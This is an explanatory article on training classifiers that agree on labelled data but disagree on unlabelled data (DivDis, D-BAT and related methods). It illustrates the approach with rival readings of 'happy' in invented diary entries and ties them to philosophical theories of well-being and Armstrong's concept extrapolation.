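# Training disagreeing classifiers to expose rival readings of "happy" and "better off"

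## Why does a classifier trained on "happy" or "better off" settle on one reading among several?

Training disagreeing classifiers is a machine-learning technique for labels whose meaning the training examples leave open. A classifier is a program that assigns a category to an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text. To build one, people usually collect inputs, label each with the right category, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Disagreement training produces several classifiers instead of one. They agree on the inputs that have labels (labelled data) but differ on inputs that don't (unlabelled data), so a person can see what the labels left undecided.

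Words like "happy" and "better off" can mean several things. Suppose a psychologist collects diary entries and marks each one "happy" or "not happy". In every entry marked "happy", the writer reports both pleasant feelings and a life going the way he or she wants. In every entry marked "not happy", the writer reports neither, so the collection has no examples of one without the other.

Then an entry arrives from the mother of a three-week-old baby. She has slept four hours, her back hurts, she cannot remember when she last enjoyed a meal, and this is exactly the life she hoped for. A rule based on pleasant feelings would label her not happy, and a rule based on whether her life is going as she wanted would label her happy, though both rules fit every entry the psychologist marked. Each rule is a reading, or extension, of the label, meaning a way of applying it to every case, including cases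 unlike the training examples. The mother's entry is a conflict case, an input on which at least two readings give different answers.

With two yes-or-no features there are four kinds of entry. The labels fix the answer for two kinds, and a rule may go either way on each of the other two, which makes four readings in all:

| The entry reports | Label in the data | "Feels good" | "Life as wanted" | "Both" | "Either" |
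|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant feelings and a life as wanted | happy | happy | happy | happy | happy |
| Neither | not happy | not happy | not happy | not happy | not happy |
| Pleasant feelings only | none | happy | not happy | not happy | happy |
| A life as wanted only (the new parent) | none | not happy | happy | not happy | happy |

The last two columns show combined readings, which are rules that join features. The diaries are invented, so any conclusions from them rest on calculation or argument. Most experiments in this field also use planted two-way ambiguities.

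### Happiness as a bundle of features

In AI safety, the worry about such words goes back to Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2020 he introduced the term "model splintering" for what happens when the features behind a concept stop occurring together, so that it is no longer clear how to apply a goal defined on the concept. Happiness became one of his regular examples. His post *Reward splintering for AI design* treats it as a label for a collection of correlated features, including a feeling of well-being, certain brain chemicals, genuine smiles and the answer "I am happy" in surveys.

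In the post's toy example, an AI system receives a reward of 1 whenever a person clicks "I'm happy with that interaction". Later the system also starts to detect smiles, which match clicks almost perfectly in the old data. Its goal could now be to maximise clicks, smiles or some mixture of the two. The choice matters only when clicks and smiles differ, as when a smiling person leaves before the survey or a bored one clicks at random.

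Armstrong calls the remedy "concept extrapolation", which means extending a concept to a new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, illustrates it with the concept of death. A stopped heart was once a good definition of death because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain came with it. A police system trained on that definition today would arrest heart transplant surgeons. In this case, doctors and lawmakers have mostly settled on one successor, brain death.

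Philosophers have long argued over several readings of "better off." They usually divide theories of well-being into three families, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to hedonist theories, a life goes well for a person to the extent that it holds more pleasure than pain. According to desire theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person beyond any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy.

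The diary readings "feels good" and "life as wanted" are crude versions of the first two. Some philosophers defend combined readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes hybrid theories on which certain goods benefit a person only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. The same entry separates two uses of "happiness", one for a passing state of contentment and another for the quality of a whole life. Philosophers also dispute the threefold division itself, so engineers have no agreed list of readings to look for.

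Philosophers also construct conflict cases. Robert Nozick's experience machine gives a person whatever experiences she would most enjoy, such as those of writing a great novel, without her writing one. She would be well off according to hedonism, but less well off according to desire theories if she wanted to actually write the novel. A diary classifier wouldn't help with this case, because she would sincerely write that everything was going as she wanted.

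### The set of classifiers that fit

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, one of the main papers on disagreement training, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) call a dataset underspecified when several plausible rules describe it equally well. Their running example is a set of pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier can sort the pictures by animal and another by background, and both will sort them perfectly. They also cite a naturally occurring medical example. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain used to treat it, so a classifier can score well by detecting drains. It then does badly on the patients who matter most, those who haven't been treated yet.

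The idea has an exact form. Let $p$ be the distribution from which the labelled examples come, $\mathcal{F}$ the set of classifiers under consideration, and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ the average error of classifier $f$ on cases drawn from $p$. The near-optimal set at level $\varepsilon$ is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \,\},$$

that is, every classifier whose error on the labelled distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. All four diary readings belong to it even at $\varepsilon = 0$. The cause is complete correlation: pleasant feelings and a life as wanted always occur together in the labelled data, so no labelled entry tells them apart.

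The standard check on a classifier is to train it on part of the labelled data and measure its accuracy on the part held out. This catches a classifier that has memorised its examples, but it cannot pick out the intended reading. If two classifiers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. With error measured as the share of wrong answers, two members of the near-optimal set can therefore differ on at most $2\varepsilon$ of the cases drawn from $p$. When $\varepsilon$ is 1%, at most 2% of held-out entries, on average, can help choose between them, and their true error rates lie within one percentage point of each other. In the diary example $\varepsilon$ is zero, so no held-out entry can help. Collecting a million more diaries from the same source would change nothing, because that source contains no new parents.

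Data from another source could help. Lee and colleagues add unlabeled inputs and count two classifiers as the same if they give the same answer on every one of them. This reduces an unmanageable space of functions to a finite list of answer patterns, but the list leaves out any distinction that never shows up in the unlabeled inputs. If the new diaries contain no conflict cases either, all four readings produce the same pattern.

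The number of candidate readings depends on what varies in the data. In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong described images that show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but the upper left curve of the upper zero would sort the images just as well, and so would hundreds of other fragments. The two-digit split becomes the useful one when new images vary the upper and lower digits separately, though images that vary half-digits separately would favour other splits. Asked about pictures of smiling and unsmiling people with a matching word printed on them, he said that finding only two candidates there is "a human judgment of what features are important". The same holds for the diaries, where sentence length, mentions of other people and the day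 of the week could all line up with the label too.

### Why training goes to the easiest feature

Training settles on one member of the near-optimal set rather than another mainly because of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the easiest feature that predicts the label. This bias comes from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers, its weights, in whichever direction most reduces the current error. As a result, the network starts relying early on features that reduce error quickly.

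A model with only two weights already shows the effect. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear classifier with a core feature of strength $\beta_c$, which always matches the label, and a shortcut of strength $\beta_s$, which matches it with probability $\alpha$. The shortcut takes over when

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c.$$

If training begins from zero, the two sides of the condition are proportional to the initial growth rates of the two weights. When the correlation is complete, $\alpha = 1$ and the condition reduces to $\beta_s > \beta_c$. The stronger feature then determines the classifier's output in every conflict case, whichever feature the labeler had in mind.

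LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a related result for a small neural network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the network using random batches of examples. Each input is a string of $d$ entries, each plus or minus one. The true label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry alone predicts it. The third entry is the shortcut, and it matches the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows, the trained network's accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and to 0% on those where it does not. This happens even with about as many training examples as would be enough to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut.

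Their proof also shows how the shortcut comes to dominate the harder rule. Both features grow geometrically early in training, but the shortcut gets a far larger initial push and pulls ahead almost at once. Soon the network classifies nearly all examples correctly and by a wide margin. This leaves little error to drive gradient descent, so growth of the harder feature slows exponentially. Complete correlation is the endpoint of this regime, where $\lambda = 0$.

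Judging whether a life is going as wanted looks rather like the harder rule, because it depends on both what the writer wanted and what happened. Moving abroad counts as going well if the writer wanted to move and badly if they didn't, and the reverse holds for not moving. Pleasant feelings, by contrast, may show in a single word such as "lovely". By that analogy, a network trained on the diaries would learn the feeling reading first and keep it. This is only an argument, and it could fail for real diaries, where people also write directly that "things are going well".

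In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a less extreme correlation (a larger fixed $\lambda$), the network did eventually learn the harder rule, in a separate group of neurons, and kept the shortcut alongside it. So labelled conflict cases are valuable when there are enough of them.

One might hope that sheer quantity of data would do the same job. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a formula that shows when it does. They model training as a search for the shortest total description of the data. A rule $r$ costs

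$$L(r) + N \cdot D(r)$$

bits, where $L(r)$ is the length of the rule itself, $N$ the number of labelled examples, and $D(r)$ the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A complex rule overtakes a simple one once $N$ exceeds

$$\frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}.$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers for the diaries, that the feeling rule takes 200 bits and the life-as-wanted rule takes 500 but predicts perfectly. If the feeling rule wastes a tenth of a bit per entry, the switch comes at 3,000 entries. If it wastes a hundredth, the switch comes at 30,000. Under complete correlation it wastes nothing, so the denominator is zero and the simpler rule is preferred at any $N$. This last result comes from the formula, not from an experiment.

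The formula itself has decent experimental support. Marty and colleagues trained networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high, and gave the images a colour and a watermark that also predicted the label. The formula predicted the dataset sizes at which the networks would switch from one feature to another, and across their configurations these predictions correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which the networks switched. They measure a rule's length by how many examples a network needs to learn it, so a "simple" rule is one that that particular network can learn from few examples. A reading that people find natural may not be simple in this sense.

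The strength of the bias also varies with the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with a newer optimizer called Muon on digit images with an added telltale pixel. SGD followed whichever feature was dominant, which helped while the pixel was faint and hurt once it was bright. Muon learned both features at the same time. But a network that has learned both features still gives one answer about the new parent. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and proposes training a network, finding the directions that dominate its weights, and training again with those directions blocked. The researchers proposing this know of no generic solution to simplicity bias.

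One trained network therefore displays only one reading, and someone who checks it against labelled diaries sees near-perfect accuracy and no sign of the other three. An ordinary ensemble, meaning several networks trained separately from different random starts, may not reveal them either. Lee and colleagues point out that each member has the same bias toward simple functions. Ten such networks may all classify the new parent as unhappy, which would look like evidence that the label has a settled meaning. To bring out a second reading, training needs an added term that penalises agreement between the classifiers on unlabeled data.

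## How are several classifiers trained to agree on the labels and disagree elsewhere?

Pushing classifiers apart would be easy if they didn't also have to fit the labels. Disagreement training therefore adds two quantities together and adjusts the classifiers to make the sum, called the loss, as small as possible:

$$\text{error on the labelled data} \;+\; \text{weight} \times \text{similarity of the classifiers}.$$

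The first part is usually cross-entropy. For one example, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct label. It is 0.01 when that probability is 99%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. The weight sets how much accuracy the classifiers may give up for more variety.

The main methods differ in how they make the classifiers disagree. DivDis and D-BAT, both from February 2022, compare the classifiers' answers on unlabeled inputs. A 2021 method uses no unlabeled data and instead compares the features the classifiers respond to.

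### Penalising classifiers that respond to the same features

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train a collection of classifiers together and penalise any two whose input gradients point in similar directions. An input gradient is a list of numbers, one per input feature, giving how fast the classifier's score rises as that feature rises.

Suppose each diary entry is described by two features between 0 and 1, the first for how pleasant the writer's feelings are and the second for how closely their life matches what they want. A classifier whose "happy" score equals the first feature has the gradient (1, 0) with respect to these features, and one whose score equals the second has (0, 1). The dot product of two gradients, which multiplies them feature by feature and adds the results, measures how well they line up. It is 1 for two copies of the feelings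 classifier and 0 for the feelings classifier paired with the other one.

The full loss for $n$ classifiers and $K$ labelled examples is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{R}(g_i \circ f) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_h g_i^{\star}(h^k) \cdot \nabla_h g_j^{\star}(h^k).$$

Here $f$ is an optional shared network that turns the $k$-th example into a list of features $h^k$, and $g_i$ is the $i$-th classifier, which takes those features as input. $\mathcal{R}$ is the classifier's error on the labelled data, $\nabla_h g_i^{\star}$ is the gradient of the classifier's highest score, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty.

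Every term in this formula concerns labelled examples, so it may seem odd that the classifiers end up disagreeing elsewhere. The reason is a standard approximation for a point $h$ near a labelled example $h^{\text{tr}}$:

$$g_i(h) \approx g_i(h^{\text{tr}}) + (h - h^{\text{tr}}) \cdot \nabla_h g_i^{\star}(h^{\text{tr}}).$$

The labels force the first term to be the same for every classifier. The penalty makes the second term differ between classifiers, and that term grows with distance from the labelled example. For example, both diary classifiers score a labelled entry at (1, 1) as 1. The new parent's entry is a step of (−1, 0) away, at (0, 1). There the feelings classifier's score drops to 0, while the life-as-wanted classifier's score stays at 1. The two classifiers disagree about her even though training included no entry like hers.

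The method is weaker on real diaries, which have thousands of features rather than two. One classifier could respond to "lovely" and another to "delightful". Their gradients would have a dot product of zero, yet both would apply the feelings reading. An experiment on images suggests the same weakness. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, applied the gradient penalty to pairs of classifiers on images with a 0 or 1 in the upper half and a 7 or 9 in the lower half, where both halves predicted the label. When they tuned for a compromise between accuracy and variety, none of the pairs captured either digit well. When they tuned to keep accuracy near 100%, the classifiers learned little about the lower digit. They attribute this to the many ways gradients can be perpendicular while carrying the same information, and suggest that the method needs more classifiers.

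The method does work with more classifiers, at least on small images. Teney and colleagues built collages of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. Each block came from one of two classes, and in the labelled data all four blocks predicted the label perfectly. To find out which block a classifier used, they tested it on collages where only one block matched the label and the other three were random. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier in each collection, averaged over five runs.

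| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 networks with the gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Ceiling: only this block predicts the label in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All 32 ordinary networks relied on the digit alone, so different random starts produced no variety. The penalised collection contained a classifier for each of the four blocks in every run, though more of its members relied on the easier blocks than on the object photograph. The experiment is one of the few with more than two planted readings. The scores depend on knowing which classifier is best for each block, which requires information beyond the labelled data.

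### Independent heads on a shared network

Lee and colleagues' *Diversify and Disambiguate* introduced DivDis, which compares answers instead of gradients. It trains one network with several heads, small classifiers that share every layer except the last. In the diversify stage, the heads learn to fit the labels and to differ on unlabeled inputs. In the disambiguate stage, somebody picks a head using extra information, such as a few new labels.

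Lee and colleagues reject simply rewarding heads for giving different answers, because two heads can disagree on every unlabeled input and still use the same feature. For any head, there is an "adversary" that outputs the exact opposite on each of those inputs. In the diary example, the adversary of a head that detects pleasant feelings outputs "not happy" for every unlabeled entry with pleasant feelings and "happy" for every one without. It still detects pleasant feelings, with its output flipped, so a person would learn nothing about whether lives were going as wanted by comparing the two heads.

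So DivDis aims for independence. Two heads are independent if the answer of one gives no help in predicting the answer of the other. The loss has three parts:

$$\sum_i E_i \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I_{ij} \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i B_i.$$

$E_i$ is the cross-entropy of head $i$ on the labelled data, $I_{ij}$ is the mutual information between heads $i$ and $j$ on the unlabelled data, and $B_i$ is a penalty that keeps head $i$ from giving every input the same answer. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the last two terms.

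Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\, \ln \frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\, p_j(b)}.$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabeled inputs on which head $i$ answers $a$ and head $j$ answers $b$, $p_i(a)$ is the share on which head $i$ answers $a$, and $p_j(b)$ is the share on which head $j$ answers $b$. If the heads are independent, $p(a,b)$ equals $p_i(a)\,p_j(b)$ for every pair of answers, so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero. With natural logarithms, the sum is measured in nats.

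Now suppose the unlabeled diaries contain equal numbers of four kinds of entry: pleasant feelings only, a life as wanted only, both, and neither. The first two kinds are conflict cases, so the mix rate is 50%. Two identical feelings heads both answer "happy" on half the entries and both answer "not happy" on the other half. If the heads were independent, each of these pairs of answers would occur on only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the entries. The ratio of the actual share to the independent share is therefore 2 for both pairs, and the mutual information is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. A feelings head and a life-as-wanted head give each of the four possible pairs of answers on a quarter of the entries, as independent heads would, so their mutual information is 0.

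The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| Pair of heads | Share of unlabeled entries on which they differ | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "Feels good" and an identical copy | 0% | 0.693 |
| "Feels good" and its exact opposite | 100% | 0.693 |
| "Feels good" and "life as wanted" | 50% | 0 |
| "Feels good" and "both" | 25% | 0.216 |
| "Both" and "either" | 50% | 0.085 |

The penalty is the same for the flipped head as for the copy, as Lee and colleagues intended. Among the four readings that fit the labels, it is lowest for the pair of single-feature readings and higher for any pair that includes a combined reading. At this mix rate, two heads trained on the diaries should therefore drift toward "feels good" and "life as wanted" and away from "both" and "either". This prediction comes from a calculation with idealised heads, and it is a drawback for anyone who thinks a combined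 reading is correct.

The third part of the loss deals with a loophole. A head that outputs "happy" for every unlabeled entry has zero mutual information with any other head, because an answer that never varies reveals nothing. Such a head can still fit the labelled data if it has some way to tell the two collections apart, such as a difference in formatting. The term that closes the loophole is

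$$B_i = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i) \,\|\, p(y)\big).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero only when they match. The distribution $p(\hat{y}_i)$ gives the shares of head $i$'s answers on the unlabeled data. The engineer chooses $p(y)$, often using the shares in the labeled data. If half the labeled diaries say "happy", a head that always gives the same answer receives a penalty of 0.693. A "both" head, which combines the readings, answers "happy" on a quarter of the unlabeled entries instead of half, so its penalty is 0.131.

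Each training step draws a batch of labeled inputs and a batch of unlabeled ones. Because the heads output probabilities, the program estimates $p(a,b)$ by multiplying the two heads' probabilities for each unlabeled input and averaging over the batch. It then computes the three parts and adjusts the whole network. This takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step. In a toy task with points on a plane, the two heads at first learned nearly the same rule. After about 100 steps, when they had largely fitted the labels, one head came to use the horizontal position and the other the vertical.

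Training adjusts the shared network along with the heads. This matters because a head can only use features that the shared network passes on. If simplicity bias has already removed all information about whether a life is going as wanted, no head can recover it. Pagliardini and colleagues raise this objection to methods built on a fixed, pre-trained network.

### Rewarding outright disagreement

The method of Pagliardini and colleagues, called D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), uses separate networks and trains them one after another. The first, $h_1$, learns from the labelled data in the ordinary way. The second, $h_2$, learns from the same labels with an added penalty for agreeing with the first:

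$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{(x,y) \in \hat{\mathcal{D}}} \mathcal{L}(h_2(x), y) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{\tilde{x} \in \hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{ood}}} A(\tilde{x})\Big).$$

$\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ is the set of $N$ labelled examples, each an input $x$ with its label $y$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy. $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{ood}}$ is the set of unlabeled inputs $\tilde{x}$; the subscript stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. The number $\alpha$ is the weight on the agreement penalty, which for a yes-or-no label is

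$$A(\tilde{x}) = -\ln\big( q_1 (1 - q_2) + (1 - q_1)\, q_2 \big).$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities that $h_1$ and $h_2$ give to "yes" on input $\tilde{x}$. The expression in brackets is the chance that the two models would give different answers if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. Suppose $h_1$ bases its answers on feelings and gives the new parent a 90% probability of "not happy". If $h_2$ does the same, the chance of different answers is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If $h_2$ instead gives 90% to "happy", the chance rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

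This approach rests on a worst-case argument. Nobody knows how the intended rule would label the new inputs, but it fits the labelled data. The first model, $h_1$, therefore cannot differ from the intended rule more often than it differs from the model that fits the same data and disagrees with it most. D-BAT trains $h_2$ to be that model, so the rate at which $h_1$ and $h_2$ disagree estimates how often $h_1$ might be wrong. If the four kinds of diary entry are equally common, a feelings model and a life-as-wanted model differ on half of the entries, so someone who relied on $h_1$ alone could be wrong about half of them.

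Pagliardini and colleagues first tried training both models at once, but found this unstable. On a toy problem, both models learned fairly simple rules, but neither learned the simplest one. When they trained the models in sequence, the first learned the simplest rule and the second learned another simple one. They wanted to keep the simplest rule because nobody can tell in advance that it is the wrong one. When there are more than two models, each new one has to disagree with all the earlier ones.

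They also prove a theorem for a setting almost identical to the diary example. Let $C$ and $S$ be two features and $Y$ the label, all either 0 or 1, and let all three be equal in every labelled example. Suppose the first model always answers $C$. It then answers 1 on the unlabelled combination $C=1, S=0$ and 0 on the other, $C=0, S=1$. To disagree on both, the second model must answer 0 and 1, which are the values of $S$. It must also match the labels on the labelled combinations, where they equal $S$, so it always answers $S$. If $C$ stands for pleasant feelings and $S$ for a life that goes as the person wants, D-BAT's second model learns the second reading.

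The reading $h_2$ learns depends on $h_1$, because D-BAT leads $h_2$ to the reading that gives the opposite answers on the conflict cases. If $h_1$ has learned "both", it answers "not happy" on the two kinds of conflict case, and the same steps lead $h_2$ to "either". The two readings in the middle of the table in the previous section then never appear.

Lee and colleagues' adversary is a threat here, because D-BAT does reward opposition. Since $h_2$ must also fit the labels, it can't simply reverse the feelings rule, which would get every labelled diary wrong. But if the network can easily tell the labelled and unlabelled collections apart, it could follow feelings on inputs that resemble the labelled data and reverse them on all others. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not produce varied features when separating labelled from unlabelled inputs is easier than learning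 a new feature. Large networks find such shortcuts more easily, so they need a smaller $\alpha$. The experiments used values from 1 down to one millionth. A small $\alpha$ also helps when the unlabelled data resembles the labelled data, because strong pressure to disagree would make $h_2$ give wrong answers on ordinary cases.

Pagliardini and colleagues raise a separate objection to mutual information. If all the unlabeled diaries are conflict cases, the feelings head and the life-as-wanted head always give opposite answers. Their mutual information is then 0.693, the same as for two identical heads, so DivDis would penalize the pair. They tested this with points on a plane, using unlabeled points on which the two natural rules always disagree. They fixed one natural rule and compared it with every other straight-line rule that fit the labels. Disagreement was highest for the other natural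 rule, but mutual information was lowest for a diagonal line that blended the two.

Both objections are sound, because they assume different unlabeled data. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) later wrote the two losses in one notation and showed that each works best at a different mix rate.

### How DivDis performed

The central test of DivDis used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto water or land backgrounds and labeled by type of bird. Lee and colleagues removed the 240 of its 4,795 training images that show a bird on the unexpected background, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. They used the original validation images as unlabeled data. In those images, each type of bird appears on each background about half the time, so the mix rate was close to 50%, as in the diary calculation.

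The measure was worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it gets wrong most often. Each collection had two classifiers.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| DivDis | 82.4% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, with the better member selected | 36.0% |
| Gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues | 33.4% |

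A single ordinary network scored 7.0%, so it followed the background almost every time. Selecting the better member of an ordinary ensemble added only about one point, because the ensemble contained no good member to select. The gain of DivDis therefore came from the diversify stage. When Lee and colleagues dropped the term that stops a head from giving every input the same answer, DivDis fell to 77.5%. Their comparison with the gradient penalty is less fair, because they ran it with two members and its inventors had used between 8 and 96.

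An experiment on simulated data helps explain why the ordinary ensemble did so badly. When three features all predicted the label, independently trained networks each used a roughly equal mix of the three, while each DivDis head leaned toward a different feature. The ordinary networks also resembled one another on the digit collages, where all 32 used the same single feature.

DivDis also worked on images that joined a digit and a photograph. In the labelled data, a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, but in the unlabelled data the digit and vehicle varied independently. DivDis told cars from trucks with over 75% accuracy, while ordinary training and two methods designed for weaker correlations did no better than guessing. On the four-block collages, DivDis with four heads scored 99.4% for the digit, 75.1% for the house number, 66.1% for the clothing and 53.4% for the object,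 which is barely above chance. The gradient penalty did better with 32 networks, but when its classifiers shared a network, as DivDis heads do, it found only the digit.

The experiment closest in form to the diaries used text from MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" often go with contradiction, and Lee and colleagues made this correlation perfect in the labelled data. DivDis then had a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, against 22.8% for an ordinary network and 33.3% for guessing. However, a negation word is a much cruder cue than a writer's feelings and is easy to separate from the meaning of a sentence.

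DivDis had mixed results on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities. In the original version, hair colour is the label and gender is a cue that often but not always predicts it. When both methods were tuned with knowledge of the groups, DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group, while JTT, which trains a second time with extra weight on the examples it first got wrong, scored 81.1%. Without that knowledge, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%. Still, JTT's 81.1% suggests that when the labelled data contains some examples where the cue and the label conflict, learning from them directly can beat disagreement training.

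Lee and colleagues also made four versions of CelebA, each with a different pair of attributes fully correlated. DivDis's accuracy on the worst-performing group was 85.6%, 68.5%, 67.1% and 73.5%. The 68.5% was for the label "attractive" when every attractive face in the labelled data was smiling and no other face was. An ordinary network scored 41.1% on that task. DivDis lost on one pair, wavy hair with high cheekbones, where an ordinary network reached 71.9% and Group DRO, a method that focuses on the worst-performing group, reached 83.7%. An ordinary network does well when the easy feature is the intended one, and forcing a second head to be independent cannot improve accuracy in that case.

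Two tests involved naturally occurring ambiguities. The first was the problem of drains in chest X-rays of collapsed lungs. The score was the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random patient without one. For patients without a drain, it rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis. For patients with a drain, it barely changed (0.904 and 0.902). The gain was small, and the researchers contributed to it by choosing unlabeled X-rays so that half showed a drain. They could do this because earlier work had identified the drain as the problem. For a label such as "better off", nobody has a full list of features to balance.

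The second was Camelyon17, in which a classifier has to recognise tumours in images of lymph node tissue from a hospital absent from the labelled data. With 455,954 labelled images and about 600,000 unlabelled ones, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, while the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data reached 86.7%. Pagliardini and colleagues report 93.1% for D-BAT when its unlabelled images came from the test hospital and 88.8% when they came from a different hospital, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training. These are strong results on a practical problem, but neither group identified the two rules that the classifiers had learned, so the experiment doesn't show that disagreement training revealed two readings a person could name.

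D-BAT scored lower when its unlabeled data came from a different source. On its own version of the digit-and-photograph task, it scored 73.3% when the unlabeled images contained cars and trucks, and 58.0% when they contained frogs, cats and other things instead. In a version with clothing in place of vehicles, the score fell less, from 94.8% to 89.0%. This suggests that unlabeled diary entries from a different population could still help, though perhaps much less.

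### What later researchers built

Several later methods keep the basic design but change which inputs the classifiers disagree on. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) adapts D-BAT so that it no longer needs a separate unlabeled collection. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs about 30% of the training images at random, then trains the heads to label the clean images correctly and disagree on the blurred ones. The aim is to flag unfamiliar satellite and aerial images, so any disagreement is enough, whether or not the heads' rules make sense to a person.

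*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) attaches 100 heads to a language model that scores the quality of answers, then uses a few examples of a user's preferences to weight the heads. The heads add only 0.03% to the model's size, so it is practical to keep many candidate readings of a label such as "good answer" in one model.

People who label the same text for feelings often disagree. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) trains ensembles on such labels with a term that can either preserve disagreement or suppress it. Which setting works better depends on how the annotators' disagreement is structured. The diaries were labelled by a single psychologist, so their labels contain no conflict. If several annotators had split over the new parent's entry, the labelled data would already contain a sign of two readings, and training would need to preserve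 that disagreement rather than create it.

The successor that most directly addresses the problem of competing readings is ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), named after Armstrong's term. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) describes training heads to disagree confidently on only some of the unlabeled inputs, so they can agree on entries where every sensible reading gives the same answer.

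## How often must the readings come apart in the unlabeled data?

DivDis and D-BAT each work best at a particular mix rate, the share of unlabeled inputs that are conflict cases. D-BAT's penalty can reach zero only if two heads disagree on every unlabeled input, which means a mix rate of 100%. If each head answers "happy" on half of the unlabeled inputs, DivDis's penalty is zero only when the heads disagree on exactly half of them, a mix rate of 50%.

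A new collection of diaries is unlikely to match either figure. People whose lives are going as they want usually feel good too, so the readings would conflict in perhaps one entry in ten, or one in a hundred. Nobody can count these cases without knowing which readings to compare.

### How the two losses behave at other mix rates

Benoit and colleagues tested both losses on a problem simple enough to solve on paper. They describe the unlabeled data by its "spurious ratio", the share of inputs on which an unintended rule gives the same answer as the intended one. The mix rate is one minus this number, so a spurious ratio of 0 is a mix rate of 100%. (The "mix ratio" in Lee and colleagues' experiments is something else. It describes the labelled data, and is zero when the correlation there is complete.)

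The inputs are points in a square, and every classifier is a straight line through the centre. The labelled points fill the upper left and lower right quarters. The intended rule separates left from right, a rival rule separates top from bottom, and both sort the labelled points perfectly. The other two quarters hold the conflict cases. Benoit and colleagues fixed the first classifier to the top-and-bottom rule and worked out what the second would learn. They trained DivDis's classifiers one after the other, as D-BAT does, so that the two methods would differ only in their losses.

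| Mix rate | Second classifier with D-BAT's loss | Second classifier with DivDis's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Left and right (intended) | Diagonal blend of the two rules |
| 50% | Exact opposite of the first classifier | Left and right (intended) |

Between these mix rates, the line that DivDis's loss produces turns smoothly. For a mix rate $m$ from 50% to 100%, its angle from the horizontal is

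$$90^\circ - \arctan\frac{2m-1}{m},$$

which gives 90° at 50%, 56° at 75% and 45° at 100%. The turn follows from the independence condition, which requires the two classifiers to differ on half of all unlabeled points. If three quarters of the points are conflict cases, the second classifier can follow the intended rule on only two thirds of them. On the remaining third it has to side with the first classifier.

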